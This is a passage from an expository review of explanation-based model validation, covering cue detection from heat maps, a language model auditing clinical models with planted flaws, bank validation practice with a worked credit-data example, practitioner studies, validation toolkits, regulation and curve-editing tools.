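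$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{JS}\left(P_{\text{cue}},\, P_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

in bits. $P_{\text{cue}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were seldom good enough to estimate this quantity well, so the researchers used accuracy.

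| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients maps | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On the 3D shapes, the classifier's accuracy was at least 0.98 even with maps of images that did not contain the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People see nothing unusual in those maps.

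Cardozo and colleagues also show a weakness in the similarity measures of the 2022 study. In a simplified test with invented maps, random noise scored 0.965 for detection, close to a perfect map's score of 1. The classifier's accuracy on the same noise was 0.51, correctly indicating that the maps contained no information. The similarity measures also use different scales for different kinds of explanation, so they cannot show whether maps are better than influential images.

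The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "unknown cue" differently. The uninformed participants had never heard of the cue. The classifier had no labels showing which images contained the cue, but it was trained on explanations from 70 networks that relied on it and 70 that did not. A developer who could build such a training set would already know which cue to look for.

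It is also unclear whether the classifier detected reliance on the cue. Training on altered images may change a network's maps in other ways, and the classifier may have detected those changes instead. Its near-perfect results for unrelated images make this a real possibility. A harder test would train the classifier on networks whose cues were squares and stripes, then apply it to networks whose cue was noise.

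These results and those for the age fault both show that explanations can contain more information than people use, but the remedies differ. The age fault appears as a visible spike, so an analyst can learn to check for it or have a program do so. The differences between the heat maps form no visible pattern that people could be taught to spot, and a program can detect them only after being trained on many examples of the particular fault.

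### A language model as the auditor

A large language model can read explanations, or write code to query a model, without special training for each fault. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an earlier tool, TalkToEBM, that gives a language model the curves of an EBM. TalkToEBM's developers reported that the language model could describe the curves, point out surprising effects and suggest repairs, but nobody tested whether the surprising effects held in new patients.

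Liu and Yang ran a blinded test with known answers. They used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical features for 19,435 patients, and trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network) to predict two outcomes. This gave eight clean models. They made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy:

- In one copy, they subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of a subgroup of 6 to 13% of patients. A patient whose predicted risk should be 20% would receive 8.4%.
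- In another, they reversed an established risk factor by changing the output from $f(x)$ to $f(x) - 2\,[f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})]$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor at its reference value. If atrial fibrillation had added 0.5 to the log-odds, it now subtracted 0.5.
- In the third, they added a step of 1.0, up or down, at a random point on the scale for age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

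OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It was not told which models were flawed and had access only to their predictions, which it obtained by running its own code. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. A program graded the replies by rules fixed beforehand.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. However, these runs covered only 24 flawed models, and the three runs on each model always agreed. The usual correction for such repetition is

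$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{72}{1 + 2 \times 1} = 24$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same model. The result therefore amounts to 23 successes in 24 independent tests, with a 95% interval from 80 to 99%. The one missed flaw was the smallest reversal, of a factor that had added 0.29 to the log-odds in the clean model.

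### False alarms and a purpose-written script

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the average effect was below the required 0.25 on the log-odds scale.

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present in the model but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 |
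| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

Only the claims in the last row, 15% of the total, have no support in the model. The small effects still create work for the user. EBMs and boosted trees produced about 20 reports per run, because their predictions move in steps by construction, while logistic regressions produced 1.5. Clean models produced more reports than flawed ones (17.3 per run against 10.0), so a long list of reports doesn't indicate a bad model.

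The order of the list is more useful. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, so a user who checked only the first problem in each reply would have caught it 94% of the time. The same user would have raised an alarm in six of the 24 runs on clean models (25%), because the first problem passed the check in those runs. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since "clean" means only that the researchers had not planted a flaw.

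A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose did slightly better. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave the script a list of established risk factors, and used the same measures in the script as in the check. The language model had no such list, but its instructions named the same three kinds of flaw. The test therefore does not show what a language model would find without being told what kinds of flaw to expect, which is when it would be most valuable.

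The new medical relationships that GPT-6 Astra suggested were much less reliable. An unexpected relationship can accurately describe a model and still reflect noise in the data. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 such relationships in the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. Checking them first on the training data raised the rate to 33%, about the same as the 30% for relationships from an ordinary regression scan.

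The planted flaws in this test were changes to the models' output. A fault in the data reaches a model only through training, which can weaken it. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had earlier tested a data fault using simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65 by 3.0 on the log-odds scale, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home. The network learned a shift of 1.60, just over half of the planted error. GPT-6 Astra, given a tool for running code, found the affected group in all six runs, but all six were on the same network.

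In the same study, a language model using the tool found the planted relationship in 39 of 39 runs and reported none in the 21 runs on networks without one. It did equally well with access to the network's weights or only to its predictions. Without the tool, the model could interpret small networks from their weights but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. A well-designed script again matched the language models on the audit.

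## Explanation checks in model validation

A test with planted faults ends when someone names the fault, but a bank or hospital must also find the cause, repair it and decide whether the model can go into use. Banks call this review model validation. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) divides it into three parts: conceptual soundness (whether the data, features and design suit the purpose), outcome analysis (whether predictions match real outcomes) and ongoing monitoring. Test scores belong to outcome analysis, while effect curves and attributions belong mainly to conceptual soundness.

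### From training to approval

The table shows one way to fit explanation checks into ordinary bank practice.

| Stage | Who does it | Data | Written record | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expectations | Developer and subject expert | Column descriptions only | Expected effect of each feature, and when its value becomes available | A column whose origin nobody can explain |
| 2. Data checks | Developer | Training and test rows | Missing-value codes, repeated rows, correlated columns | Copied rows across the split |
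| 3. Explanation review | Developer, then an independent validator | Fitted model, training rows, test rows | Every mismatch between a curve and its expectation | An unexplained mismatch that could change decisions |
| 4. Trace and repair | Data manager and developer | Original records | Cause, rows checked, repair | A recording error or leak that remains |
| 5. Confirmation | Validator | Later rows that nobody has used | Predicted and observed outcomes for the affected cases | Predictions that are still wrong for those cases |
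| 6. Approval | Validator and the model's owner | All findings | Signed decision and limits on use | Any open finding marked as blocking |

Sudjianto and Zhang want developers to start validating while they build the model, so that they can fix problems before deployment, but also want independent people to review the work critically. A developer can make a faulty model's explanations look harmless, so the validator should redraw the plots at stage 3. To do this, the validator needs access to both the model and the data.

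Stage 5 needs rows that were not used in the earlier stages, because a validator who chose a repair using the test rows cannot also use those rows to judge it.

Many odd effects are real, so a mismatch at stage 3 does not always have to block release. It should if nobody can explain it and it could change what happens to a customer or patient. A validator who reviews the features one by one, with the expectation next to each curve, also has a better chance of finding data faults than the people in the earlier studies, who missed most of the faults planted in the columns.

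### A credit model from expectations to approval

Suppose a bank fits an EBM to 20,000 personal loans to predict which applicants will default within 12 months. Before training, the developer and a credit analyst write down what they expect.

| Feature | Expected effect on risk | Known when the customer applies? | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Falls, then levels off | Yes | As expected |
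| Debt-to-income ratio | Rises | Yes | As expected |
| Share of card limit in use | Rises | Yes, from the previous month | As expected |
| Months since last missed payment | Highest at 0, then falls | Yes | Lowest at 0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the last feature is unrelated to the others. The model's predicted default rate falls as expected, from 16% for customers with a value of 1 to 6 months to 10% for 7 to 12 months and 6% for 13 to 24 months. But for customers with a value of 0, it predicts only 2.7%. Taken literally, this means a customer who missed a payment this month has about a sixth of the risk of someone who missed one a few months ago. The validator also notices that 15,500 of the 20,000 customers have a value of 0.

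The validator picks 200 of those 15,500 rows at random, and a data manager looks them up in the payment ledger. Six customers had missed a payment in the month they applied, and 194 had never missed one. The ledger leaves the field empty for customers who have never missed a payment, but the program that exports the data turns every empty field into 0. A search of the whole ledger finds 15,000 customers who have never missed a payment and 500 with a genuine 0.

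The size of the sample matters. If a share $q$ of the rows belongs to the smaller group, the chance that a random sample of $m$ rows contains none of them is about

$$(1-q)^m$$

Here $q$ is 500/15,500, or 3.2%. A sample of 20 rows would have missed the smaller group 52% of the time, and the validator might have concluded that every 0 means "never missed a payment". With 200 rows, the chance of missing the group is about 0.1%.

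The data manager changes the export program so that empty fields stay empty. The developer rebuilds the table, gives customers who have never missed a payment their own category, and refits the model.

| Payment history | Customers | Defaults | First model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never missed a payment | 15,000 | 300 | 2.7% | 2% |
| Missed one this month | 500 | 120 | 2.7% | 24% |
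| Missed one 1–6 months ago | 1,500 | 240 | 16% | 16% |
| Missed one 7–12 months ago | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 10% |
| Missed one 13–24 months ago | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | 6% |

Ranking customers by this feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.67 with the faulty data and 0.74 with the corrected data. The lower score alone would not have suggested an error. Comparing predictions with outcomes at each stored value would not have revealed one either, because 2.7% of the customers with a stored 0 actually defaulted.

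The validator then tests both models on later loans that nobody has used so far and that are old enough to show who defaulted. Among these borrowers, 100 had missed a payment in the month they applied, and 23 of them defaulted. A simple test compares this number with each model's prediction:

$$z = \frac{O - \sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

$O$ is the observed number of defaults and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of default for borrower $i$. If the predictions are right, $z$ should usually lie between -2 and 2. The first model predicted 2.7 defaults, which gives $z = 12.5$, while the refitted model predicted 24, giving $z = -0.2$.

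If the live system still sends 0 for customers who have never missed a payment, the refitted model will estimate the risk for the bank's safest applicants at 24%. The validator therefore approves the model only if the live data feed passes a test.

| Entry | Signed finding |
|---|---|
| Observation | Predicted risk is lowest at 0 months since the last missed payment, where the analyst expected the highest |
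| Cause | The export program turned empty fields into 0, which affected 15,000 rows |
| Consequence | Customers who had just missed a payment received a risk of 2.7% instead of 24% |
| Repair | The data manager corrected the export, and the developer added a category and refitted the model |
| Fresh data | 23 of 100 such borrowers defaulted, and the refitted model expected 24 |
| Condition | The live feed must send the new category |
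| Decision | Reject version 1, and release version 2 once the condition is met |
| Signatures | Validator and model's owner, with the date |

### The European central banks' securities database

*Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) describes a real exchange between developers and data managers. The Centralised Securities Database gives European central banks information on about 7 million live securities, such as bonds, shares and fund units. Fixed rules flag suspicious records, and data managers at the national central banks confirm or correct them. The system logs each change.

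The team used a log of more than a million changes to train models that predict which records a manager would correct. They ranked the records for review by the predicted probability of an error multiplied by the value of the security, so likely errors in large bond issues come near the top. When preparing features, they replaced dates with the time between two events, because a model might otherwise learn a particular date instead of a pattern.

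Explanations help when someone who uses the data finds an error that the model has missed. The data managers report the error to the team, who first confirm that the model failed to flag the record. They then look at similar training records, the features that contributed to the prediction, and simple rules that describe the model's logic. Mougan and colleagues say that a Shapley ranking is useful for detecting leakage, but they do not name a leaking column or give the model's scores with and without it. The paper is therefore better evidence of how a public institution uses the check than of how well it works.

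The team found a serious weakness another way, by using a second test set. Managers had made most of the logged corrections with a tool that changes many records at once, but the team wanted to use the model in a different tool, where managers review flagged records. The team therefore tested the model on all later corrections, and then on only those made in the review tool. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that a manager had changed, and recall is the share of changed records that the model flagged.

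| Field | Precision, all | Recall, all | Precision, review tool | Recall, review tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue date | 0.963 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount outstanding | 0.409 | 0.762 | 0.502 | 0.230 |
| Security status | 0.456 | 0.801 | 0.455 | 0.746 |
| Dividend amount | 0.369 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.621 |

For issue dates, the model found two-thirds of all corrections but none of those from the review tool. A Shapley ranking does not reveal this problem, because it shows how the model uses its features, not whether the training records resemble those the model will process in use. The team discovered the problem before deploying a full system.

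### What practitioners report

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They distinguish model builders, model consumers and "model breakers", who are the subject experts, product managers and auditors who look for problems. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "model white paper" early on that explains what each feature means, how the developers construct it and why its use should not break the law. This white paper is similar to the sheet of expectations in the credit example, although Hong and colleagues do not mention a predicted shape for each effect.

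One interviewee, a data scientist in healthcare, said that discussions with colleagues in other roles sometimes reveal that "certain features are maybe not properly coded". This is direct evidence that such reviews catch data faults, but it is one person's recollection, with no count of the faults found or missed. Another interviewee had learned to look below the top of an importance ranking, because the strongest features are usually obvious and the fifth or sixth is more likely to be new. Many interviewees had tried LIME or SHAP and felt uneasy about them. One said LIME gave very different results on each run, while SHAP was consistent but still only an estimate.

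The researchers recruited interviewees through acquaintances and referrals and looked for people with interpretability experience, so the study shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

Newer studies report similar uses. *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) describes developers who collect bad cases, such as clearly irrelevant search results, and use explanation tools to find the cause. This method works only after someone has noticed a bad output. In the credit example, nobody could have noticed one before the loans went wrong. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), another interview study, also treats debugging and evaluation as central uses.

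*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that judging the quality of an explanation is still one of practitioners' main challenges. Nine of the 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed in *Position* (2026) used only models that people can read directly, so they did not have to verify that an explanation matched the model. They could still misread the model, as the people who overlooked planted faults in exact EBM curves did.

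### Validation toolkits

*PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes PiML, a free Python toolbox for building and testing models, aimed particularly at banks. The toolbox can train EBMs and other readable models, and explain any model with permutation importance, partial dependence, ALE, LIME and SHAP. It also measures accuracy, fairness and robustness to noise, and searches for groups of rows where the predictions are poor. A validator can load a model trained elsewhere, but must supply both the training and the test data. PiML then treats the model as a black box, even if it is an EBM whose curves the validator could have read exactly.

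The toolbox is public, so anyone can verify these functions. Its developers also state that "multiple financial institutions" have adopted it, but they name none and report no faults that a bank found with it. They also have a professional interest, as Zhang works at Wells Fargo and Sudjianto has since joined H2O.ai, which sells model-building software. The adoption claim may well be true, but adoption does not show how many faults the toolbox detects.

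PiML's *Data Quality (Integrity Check)* documents checks for missing values, mixed data types, correlated columns and repeated rows. If a repeated row appears in both the training and the test set, the program marks it as leakage. In the documentation's example of hourly bike-hire data, it marks rows 13,559 and 13,727, which are 168 rows apart, the number of hours in a week. Both describe four in the morning on the same weekday, with the same weather and six bikes hired. They are probably two different nights that happened to match, so a validator should check the dates before deleting either.

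The toolbox would probably have missed the fault in the credit example without a person to read the curve for months since the last missed payment. The export program had replaced every empty field with a number, so the check for missing values would have found none. The search for poor predictions would have found nothing unusual at 0, because the predicted and observed default rates agreed there. The curve would have shown the fault clearly, but only to someone who expected high risk at 0.

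In their list of data checks, Sudjianto and Zhang recommend looking for missing values and give filling in the mean as one way to handle them. They do not suggest examining the fitted curve at the filled-in value, where the curve for the P/F ratio dipped.

### What supervisors ask

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It has four points that bear on explanation checks:

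- **Data quality.** Testing during development may include a critical assessment of the quality and relevance of the data. Validators should also assess and document how the developers selected the data.
- **Conceptual soundness.** For some models, validators can examine the underlying theory. For others, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They do not prescribe a method or a threshold.
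- **Independence.** The regulators want "effective challenge" from experts who are objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.
- **Timing.** Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank has an urgent need, it can start earlier, but it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

The guidance is not binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it would apply to the EBM in the credit example.

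On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Banks that buy a model may not receive its code or data. The principles still apply, and the Federal Reserve advises such banks to understand the model's design and the data its developers used. Without the original records, a validator can find an odd curve but cannot carry out stage 4, so the supplier would have to do the tracing and show the evidence.

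The European Union's AI Act is stricter because it is law. It lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and decide how to address them. The article does not require effect curves or attributions, but a signed finding like the one above would help a bank show that it had looked for errors.

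These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for credit scoring and the other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

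### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Sound when | Check on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | The original records still hold the true values | Compare new live values with the originals, and predictions with outcomes for the affected cases |
| Recode | One stored value has several meanings, and another record can separate them | Confirm that the live system sends the new codes, and compare outcomes for each code |
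| Drop the feature | It leaks the outcome, its use is unlawful, or nobody can establish what it means | Refit, measure the loss, and test whether other columns can predict the deleted one |
| Constrain the shape | The records are correct, experts agree on the direction, and the data are noisy or sparse | Compare the model with an unconstrained one, overall and in the range that changed |
| Edit the fitted curve | The model's use differs from the conditions in the data, or a range has no rows | Compare predictions with outcomes in the edited range if it has rows, and otherwise record the expert's reasons |

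A constraint can hide a recording error. Suppose the bank had not traced the zeros and had only required that risk never rise as the months since the last missed payment increase. The model would then have to give customers with a 0 at least as much risk as everyone else. But that group holds 15,500 people with a default rate of 2.7%, far below the other groups. The best curve that satisfies this rule is a flat line at 4.5%, the average for all customers, which has the same effect as dropping the feature. A validator should therefore ask to see the unconstrained curve, which would have shown the fault.

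Editing the curve would be worse. Raising it to 24% at a value of 0 would give the right risk for 500 customers but far too high a risk for the other 15,000. The model would predict 3,720 defaults among these 15,500 customers, when only 420 occurred. The same problem ruled out editing the curve for the P/F ratio, but not the one for heart rate.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets people without programming skills edit the curves of an additive model on screen. They can delete an effect, flatten part of a curve, draw a straight line across a jump, or make a stretch rise or fall throughout. For a rising stretch, the program finds the new scores $g_k$ that solve

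$$\min_{g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_K} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(g_k - f_k)^2$$

where $f_k$ is the original score of bin $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of rows in it. If three bins have scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 and contain 100, 100 and 300 rows, the second and third break the rule. The program replaces both with their weighted average, 0.225, and leaves the first alone.

In one session, the team removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model, smoothed the jump in risk at age 86, and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. It finds such differences by comparing each feature's distribution among the affected patients with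 its distribution among all patients.

In another session, a physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model predicted lower risk when blood pressure was very low, the opposite of what doctors expect. Only 19 of 5,000 patients had readings more than 20 units below normal for their age, and those readings were probably errors. The physician still raised the predicted risk in this range, preferring a false alarm to a missed case. That edit is defensible, but it leaves the errors in the data. The same dataset also included temperatures as low as 10°F, which no living patient can have. A rule that rejects impossible readings when staff enter them would deal with the cause.

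Neither session tested the edits on fresh data, because the 5,000 patients used in each session came from the training rows. The program accepts a separate validation set, and a validator should insist on one. Even then, a fall in accuracy does not show that an edit is wrong. Removing the asthma effect, for example, should make predictions worse for patients who received the usual care.

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, four of them in finance, to try the program on a loan model. All seven had seen implausible effects in their own work. Most dealt with them by changing the features, and at one participant's company a legal compliance team decided which features to keep. Another participant trained many models and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends. A third had written a program that automatically smoothed the curves, enforced their direction and removed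 the effects of missing values. Such automatic correction is risky because it can erase the evidence of a fault before anyone sees it.

The participants liked the program, but the researchers had recruited them from the users of a related software library and did not measure whether their edits improved the model. The participants also disagreed about what to edit. The loan model predicted that people with a debt-to-income ratio near zero were less likely to repay than people with a little debt. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five would still have removed the effect, one because other features covered experience with credit and the other because people should not be penalized for having no debt. Of the other three, one kept the effect and one wanted to ask a finance expert first.

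One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer saves every edit with a time and a comment, and requires the user to confirm each one before saving the model. The same participant thought this history would help in documenting the model for auditors. Wang and colleagues accept that these safeguards cannot prevent a careless or malicious edit, so someone other than the editor should review the history and test the edited model before approving it.
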